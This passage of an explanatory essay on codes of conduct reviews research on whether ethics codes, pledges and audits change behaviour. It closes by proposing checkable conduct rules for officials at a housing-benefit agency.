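| GDPR code with a monitoring body | The monitoring body, then the data protection authority | Suspension or exclusion, and a possible fine if the conduct also breaks the GDPR |
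| Voluntary code under the AI Act | Whoever the code names, which may be nobody | Nothing under the Act |
| Technical code or standard | The customer, or an assessor it hires | Nothing by itself, but possibly the contract |
| Conduct rules for officials | Managers. In the UK, the Civil Service Commission also hears complaints | A warning, demotion or dismissal, and prosecution if the act is a crime |

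### Whether codes change behaviour

The study that critics cite most often found no effect from a code of ethics. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios with an ethical choice. Participants told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, made much the same choices as those who hadn't received it.

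The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. If half of the 168 participants saw the code, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The participants were also responding to imaginary situations, and nobody was going to check what they did or punish them. The result is good evidence that handing developers a general code just before a decision won't greatly change their judgement.

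Larger reviews of business codes found similar results. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies in 2008. About a third found that codes worked, another third found no significant effect, and most of the rest found weak or mixed results. The results differed partly because the studies measured different things, often by asking employees about their own behaviour. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies of unethical choices at work. Once they accounted for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. These were mostly correlations, and companies that enforce their codes may also hire more honest people.

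A newer and much larger experiment is more encouraging about promises. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first made one of 21 honesty pledges. Ten of the pledges raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect, and experts were poor at predicting which pledges would work. The players made their pledge just before they had a chance to cheat, and only small sums were at stake, so the effect on an official who signed a code of conduct years ago is likely to be weaker.

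The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from a field experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages (Olken, 2007). Benjamin Olken told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. A good deal of money still disappeared, so even a guaranteed audit deters only some people.

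### The case for codes with consequences

Defenders of codes reply that McNamara and colleagues tested a part of a code that nobody should rely on. They argue that a code works by defining a breach clearly enough for other people to act on it. The ban on lottery employees buying tickets supports this view. It didn't stop Tipton, but because of it he had to disguise himself with a hood and use a chain of intermediaries, whose odd behaviour started the investigation. Prosecutors could not have charged him under a general appeal to honesty.

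Clear rules also make misconduct harder to excuse. The judge who sentenced Tipton noted that Tipton seemed to regard the scheme as exploiting a hole in the system, like counting cards at a casino. An official who signs a rule against deciding a relative's claim and then breaks it can't easily say they were only being helpful, and a tribunal is more likely to uphold their dismissal.

Procurement can give voluntary codes some force. An agency can require its supplier to meet EN 304 223, have an assessor confirm it and end the contract if the supplier stops complying. Britain already does something similar with Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate that many government suppliers must hold. According to the government, organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The controls probably explain only part of the difference, because organisations that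 seek a certificate are likely to be more careful anyway.

The reply is convincing for rules where evidence shows whether people followed them. There is no such evidence for "Act with integrity", so the housing-benefit agency would do better to write a short code in which each rule comes with a way to check compliance.

| Rule | How somebody checks it | If an employee breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't decide a claim from a relative or friend | Auditors compare a sample of decisions with declared relationships, and investigate tips | Another official decides the claim again, and a disciplinary hearing follows |
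| Don't open files you have no task for | Software lists each official's searches that match no assigned case | A warning the first time, then loss of access |
| Don't install a change you wrote | The deployment program refuses it, and auditors review attempts to get around this | Immediate loss of access and an investigation |
| Report any change you can't explain | Auditors plant a harmless one twice a year | Training. Punishment would discourage reports |

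The first rule is the hardest to check, because officials have to declare their own friendships and a corrupt official won't. Assigning claims at random and hiding names help more than declarations in such cases. The other rules can be checked against records the agency already keeps, provided that the people who read the records don't work for the people named in them.
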